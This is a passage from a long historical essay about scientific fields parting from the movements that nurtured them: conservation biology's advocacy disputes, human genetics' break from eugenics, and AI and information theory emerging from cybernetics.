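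Word counts are limited evidence because they show what an article is about, not whether its author thinks the theory useful. Authors may also have learned to play down theory when writing for conservation journals, in which case the journals have specialised more than the scientists have. But the researchers' explanation fits a field with a mission. If the goal is to save species, and persuading farmers does more for them than modelling food webs, then the field should study farmers. *A Mission-Driven Discipline* (Meine, Soulé and Noss, 2006) had already described a field that continually took in ideas from the social sciences and humanities. Ecologists had no such reason to change what they studied. Their staying with the same subjects does not show that the 1945 vote held them back, since most old sciences change slowly whatever their rules on lobbying.

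Recruitment also changed, even though the field had not broken from the movement. Soulé told Sridhar that conservation biology was becoming "more of a career path, rather than a passion", a way to get a job and publish papers. He regretted this but thought it inevitable. People expect separation to replace believers with professionals, but this may simply happen when a field has jobs to offer.

### Fighting over the values

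Soulé's article stated the field's values but not how far members should go in promoting them. In 2004 the SCB asked its members to comment on a draft code of ethics. Of the 93 who replied, 18 approved of the draft as it stood. The society published the comments in *Revision of SCB Code of Ethics (Statement of Values)* (2004), and some of them resembled views held in the ESA in 1943. One member warned that the role of scientists as activists had caused major disagreement in organisations like the SCB. Another complained that nearby colleges taught students not to advocate anything, on the grounds that their reputations and careers were at stake.

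The longest argument was over a clause that put the burden of proof on anyone proposing a potentially harmful action. An advocate for mountain biking pointed out that no one could prove a cycle path harmless, and that science can measure damage but cannot determine how much is acceptable. The committee thought that such critics had misread the clause, but it replaced the wording with a reference to the precautionary principle. It also strengthened a neighbouring clause so that members would "advocate" the use of reliable information rather than "encourage" it.

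Positions in the published debate were also mixed. In *On Advocacy*, Nelson (2009) reviewed the arguments and found a surprising number of papers that could not be placed on either side, and many that argued for both. One author warned that conservation biology might slide into advocacy, then urged conservation biologists to work in ways that seem to contradict the objectivity of the sciences they came from.

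In 2012 the editor of the society's journal, *Conservation Biology*, lost her job after asking some authors to remove advocacy statements from their papers, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*, which cites a report in *Science*. That account gives the order of events but not the society's reasons, so it doesn't establish that the society dismissed her for being too neutral. Still, the episode shows how differently the two societies had developed, since Shelford's opponents had thought lobbying improper for a scientific society.

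The society's president at the time was comfortable with advocacy. The president wrote in an essay for the Endangered Species Coalition that supermajorities of members had consistently supported advocacy, and that the society was for conservation biology, not merely about it.

A dispute then arose over which values the field should have. Kareiva and Marvier (2012), in *What Is Conservation Science?*, proposed new principles to replace Soulé's. They argued that because people now dominate the planet, conservation must take them into account and become a broader field that treats social and natural systems as closely linked. In practice this meant protecting places where people live and work, and cooperating with corporations. Peter Kareiva was the chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, the organisation that had grown out of Shelford's committee. He had testified in court in the early 1990s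 for the protection of the spotted owl and its forests, and he remembered the loggers who sat at the back with their children on their laps, holding signs that said he cared more about owls than about their children.

Soulé was appalled, and in *The “New Conservation”* (2013) he wrote that its central claim, that people will care more for nature as they grow richer, lacked evidence. He thought the evidence pointed the other way, because richer people use more of the Earth's resources. This reply is only partly convincing, since people could care more for nature and still consume more of it. Their higher consumption does suggest that caring more might not help much. Soulé also asked which species would survive if economic growth replaced long-term protection in secure reserves, which is harder for Kareiva's side to answer.

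Some of the disagreement was about facts, such as whether parks work when the people around them are hungry and angry. The rest was about whether conservation is for nature's sake or equally for people's, which no study could settle. The dispute became very unpleasant. Soulé, the biologist E. O. Wilson and others wrote to the president of The Nature Conservancy to complain about Kareiva, and another ecologist compared him in print to a prostitute working for industry. In November 2014 more than 200 environmental scientists signed an appeal in *Nature* that described the quarrel as inhibiting funding and halting progress, and called for a conservation ethic with room for both views.

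In 2019 Soulé told Sridhar that he doubted that intrinsic value exists, because the value people see in living diversity is a matter of human psychology. He had earlier called the postulate that diversity has intrinsic value the most fundamental of the four. Yet he kept the other three and still disagreed with Kareiva, so his practical commitments evidently did not depend on the philosophical claim that was supposed to support them.

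### What openness cost

People who want scientists to keep quiet about their values usually say that advocacy damages credibility. Garrard and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond advocacy*, found little evidence for this within academia. They point to eminent scientists who were also advocates, including Wilson and Jane Goodall, and say the main danger is advocacy based on poor evidence. They also cite surveys in which conservation biologists supported open, evidence-based policy advocacy in scientific papers, and 87% of scientists thought scientists should take an active part in public policy debates.

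This support is weaker than it looks, partly because Garrard and colleagues themselves favour advocacy. Wilson and Goodall were famous for their research before most people knew them as campaigners, and a list of eminent scientists would leave out a young one whose career had suffered for advocacy. The surveys record what scientists approve of, but an advocate usually needs the trust of legislators, loggers and the general public.

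More worryingly, shared values may affect which findings scientists are willing to believe or publish. *The Science Police*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a paper that the Canadian ecologist Mark Vellend submitted to *Nature* in 2013. Ecologists knew that species were dying out worldwide and had assumed that diversity was falling locally too. Vellend and his collaborators combined many earlier studies and found no net loss of local plant diversity, because new species had replaced those that disappeared. *Nature* rejected the paper. One reviewer had acknowledged that the work was careful but worried that the media would report that biodiversity was not declining, and thought it important "not to pave the way" for the public to conclude this.

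A reviewer should not judge a result by how newspapers will treat it. But *Nature* rejects most submissions, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper soon afterwards. In 2014 *Science* published a study of 100 ecological communities around the world that also found no systematic local loss, so any attempt by conservationists to suppress the finding failed.

Kareiva thinks the problem is common. He told the same magazine that reviewers never criticise an article that confirms doom but hammer any article with better news. He gave the example of a 1990s paper that questioned the supposed decline of some migratory warblers. He said reviewers attacked it viciously because they feared it would undermine efforts to save tropical forests. The paper appeared in *Ecology*, the journal of the ESA, which had banned lobbying about forty years earlier. If Kareiva is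 right, a field can keep out of politics and still have this kind of bias, because its members still hope for certain results. The bias may even be easier to notice in a field that states its values, since readers know which results its members would prefer.

The SCB lost more than a third of its members in the five years to 2014, according to Carroll (2014), in *Can a Conservation‐Oriented Scientific Society Remain Relevant in the 21st Century?*, while the ESA's income from membership stayed stable. Carroll suggests three possible explanations, none of them related to advocacy: the SCB had raised its dues, scientists could now read its journal through their universities without joining, and it had only partly become a global organisation, with the costs of regional sections but few of the benefits. The Wildlife Society, another North American body, also shrank sharply before its membership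 stabilised. A loss of credibility could have played some part in the SCB's decline, but the figures can be explained without it.

Governments kept asking conservation biologists for advice. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires recovery plans based on science, and biologists who state their values openly sit on the teams that carry them out. The SCB's former president argued in the essay for the Endangered Species Coalition that such work is "simply helping the government obey the law". Openness may have done the field so little harm mainly because Congress had already decided that species should survive, much as nearly everyone agrees that cancer patients should. Scientists would take a larger risk in announcing a goal without such backing, and so do conservation biologists when they go beyond what the law requires.

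### The society since 2020

The SCB's recent "transition" is a change in how the society is run, not a departure from the conservation movement. In 2020 the society hired consultants to examine its organisation. The Society for Conservation Biology's *Restructure Overview* describes the plan that followed, which gives more power and money to the society's regions and working groups and aims to correct old inequalities in who runs it. Members unanimously approved the necessary by-laws at a special meeting on 9 March 2023 (*SCB Members Approve Revisions to the Society's Bylaws*, 2023). In 2025 the outgoing president, Vanessa Adams, wrote in *SCB Transition* that the new structure was still in its early days. She handed over to Mwesi Mugerwa, the first president from the society's Africa region.

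The society's mission has shifted slightly toward more involvement since 2004. It was then to develop "the scientific and technical means" of protecting life on Earth, and several members complained that this left out using them. The society now says it exists to advance the science and practice of conservation. In January 2026 the board of its North American section approved a definition of conservation that, according to SCB North America's *SCBNA Develops New Definition of Conservation* (2026), should guide everyone interested in protecting nature, scientist or not.

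## Human genetics and the eugenics movement

Human genetics grew up with the eugenics movement, whose aims were wrong, whereas most people agree with conservation biologists that species should survive. Francis Galton, an English polymath, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human race through better breeding. Eugenicists wanted people they considered superior to have more children, and people they considered unfit to have few or none. Governments in North America and Europe later sterilised "unfit" people by force.

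### What the movement supplied

Galton paid for the first institutions himself. He opened a small research office in London in 1904, and in 1907 it became a laboratory at University College London (UCL) under the mathematician Karl Pearson, according to Wikipedia's *Galton Laboratory*. Galton died in 1911 and left money for a chair of eugenics. Pearson held it until 1933, and the statistician Ronald Fisher for the next ten years. Pearson's journal, *Annals of Eugenics*, was subtitled *A Journal for the Scientific Study of Racial Problems*.

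Some basic tools of statistics came out of this work. Galton wanted to measure how closely children resemble their parents, which helped lead him to correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities vary together. Pearson gave it the mathematical form that statisticians still use. Ramsden's *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (2006) describes eugenics as critically important to the growth of genetics, demography and psychological testing.

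Fisher owed the movement his start in science. While he was a schoolteacher during the First World War, the Eugenics Education Society paid him £100 a year, plus train fares to London, for about a quarter of his working time. He taught himself genetics in its library and wrote his most famous early paper, published in 1918, in its offices. Biologists disagreed about whether Mendel's laws, which explained sharp differences such as the colour of peas, could explain traits like height that vary smoothly. Fisher showed they could, if many genes each had a small effect. He did this by dividing a trait's variance (a measure of how much people differ in it) into portions with separate causes. He attributed very little of it to the environment. This pleased eugenicists, because it implied that only selective breeding could make a lasting difference. Geneticists still divide variance this way.

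### What the movement did

Indiana passed the first involuntary sterilisation law in 1907, and by 1931 thirty US states had one, according to *Facing Our History* (2023), the American Society of Human Genetics' examination of its own past. The states forcibly sterilised about 70,000 people, 20,000 of them in California. Officials mostly chose people in institutions they had labelled "feebleminded", but came to target the poor and racial minorities too. In North Carolina, where welfare officials could nominate candidates, Black women accounted for 60% of involuntary sterilisations in the 1960s. Harry Laughlin, a leading American eugenicist, wrote a model law that was copied by several states and by Nazi Germany, where "racial hygiene" ended in genocide.

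From 1913, Britain let officials detain "feeble-minded" people indefinitely, but it never passed a sterilisation law. In 1931 Parliament voted 167 to 89 against a bill to legalise voluntary sterilisation. Eugenicists had campaigned for the bill using a calculation that Fisher published in 1924.

The calculation assumes that mental deficiency is recessive, so that only people with two copies of a faulty gene have it. If a proportion *q* of all copies of the gene are faulty, and people mate at random, then a proportion *q*² of people have the condition. If none of them has children, *q* falls to *q*/(1 + *q*) in the next generation. When one person in 100 has the condition, *q* is 0.1 and falls to about 0.091. The number of cases then drops by 17.4%, the figure Fisher gave, and by just over 40% after three generations.

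Progress slows as the gene becomes rarer, because healthy carriers with a single copy then have nearly all the remaining copies. Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist and committed eugenicist, calculated in 1917 that reducing cases from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. Critics of eugenics cited Punnett's number and supporters cited Fisher's, but the two calculations covered different stages of the same decline.

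The main weakness of the eugenic argument was its premise that "feeblemindedness" was mostly inherited. Much of the evidence came from the American psychologist Henry Goddard, whose family studies contained embellishment and fabrication, according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*. Fisher doubted that a single gene was responsible, but he also used Goddard's data.

### Distance without disagreement

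William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, wanted to keep it apart from eugenics. He told the Eugenics Education Society in 1921 that geneticists and eugenicists would work best "without organic connexion". He said alliances between pure and applied science were as dangerous as those of spiders, in which one partner tends to absorb the other. He thought the aims of eugenics were noble, but he wanted to protect genetics, which was still a young science.

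The Genetical Society, which Bateson had co-founded in 1919, kept to this policy after his death. In 1934 a member who bred rabbits asked the society to answer a Nazi official who had defined Jews by their percentage of "Jewish blood", an idea with no basis in genetics. Its president, J. B. S. Haldane, was an outspoken opponent of the Nazis but feared that a protest would split the society. Members voted ten to five against letting their committee comment in the press on the science of heredity.

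Like the ecologists' rule of 1945, this policy kept a scientific society out of politics, but it also kept geneticists from collectively opposing eugenics. A letter to *The Times* would hardly have changed German policy, but the society's silence did harm in Britain. The potato geneticist Redcliffe Salaman had complained in 1930 that geneticists had kept their distance from the Eugenics Society and that "retribution has overtaken us". He feared that eugenicists could now speak as though the whole profession agreed with them.

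### Penrose's different question

Lionel Penrose rejected both the aims of eugenics and association with its supporters. He had come to genetics through psychology and medicine, and in 1938 he published a study of 1,280 people with mental disabilities at an institution in Colchester. He found that their conditions had many causes, some genetic, some environmental and some a mixture. UCL made him Galton Professor of Eugenics in 1945.

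Penrose used Fisher's methods to argue against Fisher's conclusions. Brothers and sisters resemble one another in intelligence, but they share a home as well as genes, so part of the correlation must come from their surroundings. Penrose concluded that a slight improvement in the environment in one generation could easily outweigh any genetic effect of some classes having more children than others. The example suggests that better genetics was not bound to defeat eugenics, since Fisher had used more sophisticated genetics to defend it.

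Penrose also denied that any group of experts could decide which traits were desirable. In 1949 he told the Eugenics Society that the poor families it worried about were fitter, in the biological sense, than intellectuals who had few children. Two years later one of the society's leaders wrote that Penrose's pronouncements were "just about our most serious problem".

Penrose thought the practical purpose of genetics was to prevent and treat disease. He studied phenylketonuria (PKU), a recessive condition in which the body cannot break down a common component of protein. Untreated, it causes severe mental disability, but doctors can now prevent most of the harm with a special diet, so an entirely inherited condition can still respond to a change in the environment. He also studied Down syndrome. A colleague whom Cain quotes said that he held Saturday parties at UCL for his patients. Under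 Penrose, the laboratory moved from pedigrees and surveys to medical and biological experiments, and it attracted trainees from Britain, the Empire, the United States and continental Europe.

The field dropped its old names only after its work had changed. Fisher had already removed "racial problems" from the journal's subtitle, and Penrose changed the subtitle again before renaming the journal in 1954 because, according to an editorial note, it had recently consisted "almost exclusively of contributions to the science of human genetics". His own title took another nine years to change because Galton's bequest specified it, and the university's lawyers thought that changing it might forfeit the money. In the meantime, he had stationery printed without his department's name, which also contained the word "eugenics".

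The field's ambition shrank greatly, from redesigning the population to helping patients, and this was a gain. Nobody should regret that the Galton Laboratory stopped trying to decide who ought to be born, even if people who believe in settling other planets can regret that the rocket societies stopped talking about it. The science did not narrow with the goal, since Penrose had to study the environmental causes that eugenicists had neglected.

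### The same people under new names

In the United States the break was much less complete. Geneticists founded the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) in 1948 partly to restore the field's credibility after the Nazi crimes. Its first president, H. J. Muller, had attacked the eugenics movement in 1932 for supposing that the dominant classes and races were genetically superior. Yet nine of the society's presidents also served as directors or presidents of the American Eugenics Society (AES) before 1972, three of them while president of ASHG.

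Franz Kallmann, ASHG's president in 1952, had advocated compulsory sterilisation for people with schizophrenia and for their healthy relatives. Claude Nash Herndon, another president, advised North Carolina's sterilisation programme and performed operations for it. He also campaigned to name the society's highest award after his mentor, William Allan, who had promoted eugenic sterilisation. ASHG found no evidence that it had directly furthered eugenics through any position it took as an organisation, but it also found no evidence that it had tried to keep eugenicists out.

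The AES had 1,260 members in 1930, mostly wealthy people with no scientific training. By 1960 it had fewer than 400, mostly male scientists and doctors. It renamed its journal *Social Biology* in 1969 and became the Society for the Study of Social Biology in 1972. According to *American Eugenics Society (1926-1972)*, the society stated that the new name did not mark a change of interest or policy. By then it had moved away from eugenics based on race and class but had continued to support population control programmes, some of them coercive.

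Penrose also said that his journal's new name reflected changes that had already happened. But he had openly rejected the goal of improving the population by selection, while the leaders of the AES had looked for a more acceptable way to pursue it. Ramsden argues that leading geneticists and demographers joined the AES's programme in the 1960s because they thought it allowed eugenic improvement in a form consistent with democracy. We could infer very little about either organisation's aims from the renaming alone.

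Much the same happened in the Nordic countries, where university departments changed their names in the 1950s. *Race biology* recounts that human geneticists continued to advise hospitals and doctors, and that governments took about 15 years to abolish the sterilisation laws.

Genetic counselling also grew out of both human genetics and the eugenics movement. Sheldon Reed, who coined the term in 1947, was a president of the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) and a leader of the American Eugenics Society, and the heredity clinics of that period developed into modern counselling centres. Some early counsellors were directive, steering couples towards or away from having children. James Neel, ASHG's president in 1954, objected to this. A directive counsellor may use the same pedigree chart as one who explains the risk and leaves the decision to the couple, so a counsellor's aim has to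 be judged from the advice.

### Demographers and the wrong campaigners

Demographers, who study populations statistically, separated from campaigners much earlier, although not mainly from eugenicists. Margaret Sanger, the American birth control campaigner, prompted the meeting that led to the Population Association of America in 1931 and got the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health foundation, to pay for it. People expected her to become first vice-president. Frederick Osborn, a retired businessman who admired her, persuaded the meeting that the field would do better if the association stayed free of the birth control movement, and her name was withdrawn. The demographer Frank Notestein tells this story from memory in *Reminiscences*, but the association's *Our History* also reports that Osborn opposed making her an officer so that the association could keep a scientific focus.

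Notestein and his colleagues then went to what he called "organizational lengths beyond all lengths" to keep out everyone but academics. About a dozen of them would meet in an insurance company's office as a national committee and write a memorandum to the new association. They would then travel across New York to a club, meet as the association's College of Fellows, and consider the memorandum they had just written. Notestein later suspected that the academics had been more eager to keep the campaigners from capturing them than the campaigners had been to do so.

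Osborn was also a leading eugenicist and an officer of the AES. The American Philosophical Society's *A Guide to the Genetics Collections at the APS* lists him as AES secretary from 1928 to 1972. Keeping a birth control campaigner out of office in the name of science protected the association from a controversial cause, but in 1931 eugenics was still respectable enough for the association to accept.

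Osborn and his funders also connected the old organisations with the new. He was a Milbank trustee and the first executive officer of the Population Council. The Council, which the Rockefellers funded, gave the AES money and office space in the 1950s. The International Union for the Scientific Study of Population (IUSSP) describes the Milbank fund and John D. Rockefeller III as strong supporters of eugenics whose philanthropy underpinned several population organisations, including the IUSSP's own predecessor.

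Fear of controversy could distort research. In 1938 the chairman of a US government committee cut a passage from a chapter by the demographer Clyde Kiser without telling him. In it, Kiser had summarised evidence that contraception explains most of the difference in birth rates between groups and biology explains little. Notestein knew of no political pressure for the cut and blamed it on a timid academic who expected trouble.

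After the war, demographers defined their field as a social science and used eugenics as an example of what happened when biologists meddled with population. This boundary-work left a gap between demography and genetics. In 1965 three scientists who wanted the two fields to cooperate complained that demographers and geneticists were "abysmally ignorant of each other's fields".

### Did eugenics end?

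Daniel Kevles's *In the Name of Eugenics* (1985) distinguishes "mainline" eugenicists, who mistook class and race prejudice for science, from "reform" eugenicists such as Haldane, who attacked those prejudices but still hoped to improve human heredity. Kevles argues that the reformers and critics helped make human genetics a sounder science, and that "eugenics" became virtually a dirty word after the Holocaust. Nathaniel Comfort's *The Science of Human Perfection* (2012) emphasises the continuity between eugenics and medical genetics. Comfort argues that American eugenics had a medical side from early on, that medical geneticists inherited its promises of better health and human improvement, and that neither can be fully understood without the other.

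Individual careers can support a similar argument. The biologist Raymond Pearl denounced eugenics in 1927 as a "mingled mess" of bad social science and prejudice, then became a leader of the movement to limit population growth. Science for the People's *The Work of Raymond Pearl* argues that only his method changed, because he still looked to biology to solve social problems.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as eugenics. If the word means deciding on the population's behalf who should have children, Penrose broke with it, and the AES did so late and only in part. If it means any use of genetics to reduce inherited disease, it never ended, and a couple who choose a prenatal test are practising it. The second definition is too broad because it ignores the coercion that made eugenics so harmful. But Comfort's history shows that calling the work "medical" doesn't prove a clean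 break, since Allan and Herndon were doctors too.

### The societies look back

ASHG did not issue a formal statement against eugenics until 1999, when it said that it "deplores" coercive limits on reproductive freedom based on people's genes. For decades it had been reluctant to take public positions. In a 1969 paper, the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that efforts to raise the IQ scores of Black children were failing because intelligence was largely inherited. Segregationists were using the paper to oppose integrated schools, but ASHG's social issues committee declined to respond officially because it "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". This caution about the science was reasonable, but the committee could still have said that Jensen's evidence did not establish his conclusion.

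The society began to investigate its past after the police murder of George Floyd in 2020, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism*. In January 2023 it apologised for its early leaders' part in the eugenics movement and for the times it had stayed silent, and promised to consistently oppose unjust uses of genetics. Resta and Paul (2023), in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, found much to admire in its willingness to do this. Robert Resta, a retired genetic counsellor, had written about the society's links with eugenics some three years earlier, and its investigators drew on his work.

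Germany's society of human geneticists had acted sooner. At its first congress in 1989, it rejected any use of genetic testing for eugenic purposes and made the welfare of the individual and the family its standard, according to *Historical awareness and historical responsibility in German human genetics*.

The committee of UCL's inquiry noted in 2019 that institutional support for eugenics had ended under Penrose. The chair's final report in 2020 left this out and, in Cain's view, used scant evidence to cast suspicion on him. That evidence included his job title, which he had spent eighteen years trying to change.

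In 2021, Britain's Genetics Society (formerly the Genetical Society) invited historians to examine its record after its journal published an article that critics saw as a defence of Fisher's eugenics. In a study published in April 2026, the historians concluded that the society now has a responsibility to speak out against hateful misuse of genetics. In 1934, its members had voted against doing so.

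## Cybernetics and the fields that left it

Geneticists had a moral reason to break with eugenics, but most of the scientists who left cybernetics had no objection to its aims and left because they could work better without it. Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took the name from the Greek word for a steersman and made it famous with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. By the 1970s engineers and computer scientists were using many of its ideas, but few called their work cybernetics.

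### Steering by error

Suppose a ship should be heading due north but points 10 degrees too far east. The steersman reads the compass, turns the ship back towards north, and reads the compass again. This is *negative feedback*, in which a system measures the gap between its state and its goal and acts to reduce it. A thermostat does the same with temperature.

Whether the ship settles on course depends on the strength of the correction. If each correction removes a fraction *k* of the error, an error *e* becomes (1 − *k*)*e*. When *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 degrees falls to 5 and then to 2.5. When *k* is 1.5, the steersman turns too hard and the ship swings 5 degrees past north, then 2.5 degrees past it the other way, but it still settles. When *k* is 2, the ship swings between 10 degrees east and 10 degrees west forever, and above 2 the swings grow.

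Wiener asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever suffer from this fault. Rosenblueth knew of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When these patients reach for something, they overshoot, and the hand swings back and forth.

Wiener had come to cybernetics through work on anti-aircraft guns. According to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), a shell could take 20 seconds to reach its target's altitude, by which time the aircraft might be two miles farther on. Wiener worked on a machine that would use statistics to estimate an aircraft's future position from its earlier ones.

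In 1943 Wiener, Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published a paper that explained purposeful behaviour through ordinary causes. They argued that a system can pursue a goal by correcting itself according to its distance from that goal, so the future goal need not cause the present action. The same year Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as on-off switches and worked out how networks of them could carry out logic. It began to seem that one theory might cover gunners, guns and brains.

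### A common language

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation paid for a series of conferences in New York to develop this theory. The first, on 8 and 9 March 1946, was titled "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". The American Society for Cybernetics' *A Summary Account of Macy Conference Attendees and Activities* lists a core group of 21, chaired by McCulloch. The group included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. After Wiener's book came out, the physicist Heinz von Foerster suggested adding "Cybernetics" to the conferences' title. The conferences ended in 1953.

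Cybernetics was also a philosophy. Its supporters held that animals, machines and societies, whatever they are made of, can all be understood by asking what information flows through them and how they use it to correct themselves. Mead later remembered hoping for "a language sufficiently sophisticated to be used to solve complex human problems" (quoted in Umpleby 2008, *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*). This hope makes cybernetics an incubating movement, although a loose one, since its members shared an idea of how to improve the world but no plan for what the world should become.

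The movement influenced the first computers. Von Neumann was discussing a proposed "Teleological Society" to study purpose in organisms and machines when, in 1945, he wrote the standard description of a computer that stores its own program. He called its logical switches "neurons", its parts "organs" and its store "memory". *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, points out that only "memory" still sounds normal.

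### McCarthy's new name

In August 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, and three others asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer study of "artificial intelligence". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

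McCarthy explained the name "artificial intelligence" more than thirty years later, while reviewing a book about the sociology of AI. One reason, he wrote, was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'" (McCarthy, 1989, *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*). He thought the field's concentration on analogue feedback was misguided. (An analogue device represents a quantity by something that varies smoothly, such as a voltage, while a digital computer works with separate symbols.) He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

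McCarthy had given a different reason two years earlier, in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). He and Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title, and McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer project McCarthy wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". This account does not mention cybernetics. The two reasons are compatible, but McCarthy was writing from memory, and he warned in 1987 that he had looked at no documents and that the job needed a historian.

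The 1955 proposal partly supports him. It mentions neither Wiener nor cybernetics, which fits a wish to avoid both but does not prove one. Better evidence comes from McCarthy's description of his own research plans, which comes close to rejecting feedback. He wrote at the time that applying trial and error directly to the relation between a machine's senses and its movements would not produce very complicated behaviour. He wanted to apply it at a higher level, through something like language.

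However, the organisers did not reject the rest of cybernetics. "Neuron nets" came third in their list of seven topics. Marvin Minsky, one of the four organisers, had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM was simulating them on a computer. In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Kline (2011) drew on unpublished archives and found complex relationships among the three subjects, which describes the history better than the idea of a clean break.

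Cyberneticians also came to Dartmouth in 1956. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the attendance from participants' notes and places McCulloch, Bigelow and the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby among the visitors. One participant listed Wiener among the people who attended or might have attended, but he did not come. McCarthy seems to have been avoiding Wiener and a particular approach, not everyone who had attended the Macy conferences.

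Ashby's talk on 23 July suggests why the approach had begun to look limited. He described his *homeostat*, a machine of four connected units, each with a magnetic needle. When the machine was stable, the needles stayed near the centre. If a needle swung out and hit a stop, the machine changed some of its connections and tried again until it found a stable arrangement. His listeners noted that the homeostat kept no memory of earlier solutions, so after learning to handle one situation and then another, it took as long as ever to relearn the first. They also noted that the time it needed rose exponentially with the number of units. McCarthy thought the real problem was how to speed up such a search, and according to the notes Ashby agreed but had fewer ideas about how to do it.

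The new name brought little money at first. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had already supported Wiener's work with Rosenblueth, gave the Dartmouth group $7,500 of the $13,500 they had asked for. An officer called this "a modest gamble" in a letter now at the Rockefeller Archive Center. But in 1958 an MIT laboratory director was enthusiastic when McCarthy and Minsky told him they wanted to start an artificial intelligence project, and McCarthy gave the name some of the credit.

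AI's separation from cybernetics began when McCarthy chose a name that expressed a larger ambition, unlike the American Interplanetary Society, which had taken a more modest name in 1934.

### How the parts left

Control engineering had never depended on cybernetics. Harold Black of Bell Laboratories had invented a negative-feedback amplifier in 1927, and Wiener drew on an already strong engineering tradition. After the war, engineers went on designing thermostats and automated assembly lines without needing a theory of brains or societies. Some still used the word "cybernetics", and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers still has a Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society.

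Shannon's information theory appeared in 1948, the same year as Wiener's book. It measures information by how far a message reduces uncertainty. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of one fair coin toss carries one bit. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a transmission rate below which engineers can make errors as rare as they like by encoding messages well enough. The theory ignores what a message means, but people still applied it to a very wide range of subjects.

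In "The Bandwagon", a one-page 1956 editorial, Shannon complained that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He doubted that it was necessarily relevant to psychology or economics, and thought people had "sold, if not oversold" it. Noll quotes these passages in *Claude E. Shannon*. Shannon did not object to all borrowing, and had recently offered to spend part of the Dartmouth summer applying information theory to models of the brain. But he thought that applying the theory to a new field required experiments there, not just the theory's vocabulary.

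Shannon's complaint seems fair. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that most papers on the subject up to 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's work. Shannon was narrowing his field's scope, whereas scientists usually do boundary-work to expand their field or keep rivals out. Information theory could withstand this because it had theorems that engineers needed. Cybernetics had no particular set of equations of its own, and *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses this contrast to explain why information theory outlasted it.

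AI and computer science left cybernetics together. McCarthy recalled that the Dartmouth meeting was the first public emphasis on pursuing AI by programming computers rather than building special machines. Alan Turing had made the same point in 1950, but the AI pioneers McCarthy later asked had not read Turing early on. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program called the Logic Theorist to Dartmouth. Simon had told his students that January, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." The program proved theorems by searching through possible steps and using rules of thumb to drop unpromising ones.

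AI's leaders drew firm boundaries only in the 1960s, according to Communications of the ACM. They defined the field by symbol manipulation and excluded much of the work on neural networks. Newell later recalled that researchers who worked with continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, and AI researchers in computer science. Most people now entered AI through graduate training in computer science. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were four of the eleven people who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in its first decade.

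The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for much of this growth. In the early 1960s, after AI had been named, it gave the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider an office and a budget for computer science. Because AI's founders had one sympathetic funder with new money, they did not have to persuade committees of physicists and biologists. McCarthy thought AI would have developed much more slowly if they had had to.

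### Those who stayed

Von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, and Ashby later moved there from England. According to Umpleby, who took his doctorate at Illinois, the laboratory was the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s. Its members and visitors studied self-organising systems, in early work on what scientists now call complexity. Project files from 1957 to 1964 in the University of Illinois Archives (2017) contain manuscripts by McCulloch and the British cybernetician Gordon Pask. They also contain technical reports from the US Office of Naval Research, which suggest that the Navy supported this kind of research too.

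In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military-funded research to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Umpleby reports that this ended the laboratory's government funding. Von Foerster retired in 1976, and no university department existed to carry on the work.

A lunch club in Washington, whose members included officials from the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. The Soviet government was spending generously on cybernetics, hoping to run its planned economy better, and some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap". In the 1970s the society lost control of its journal in a dispute with the publisher, held no meetings for several years, and split in two for a time. It reunited but usually had fewer than 400 members.

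Many of those who remained changed the subject of cybernetics about as much as those who left, by taking up what von Foerster in 1974 called *second-order cybernetics*. An engineer who studies a thermostat treats it as separate from herself, but a second-order cybernetician also asks how the engineer's perceptions and purposes shape her description of it. The idea influenced family therapists, who are part of the conversations they are trying to change. In 1987 the society decided to concentrate almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics, and membership fell to about a hundred.

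### Why cybernetics declined

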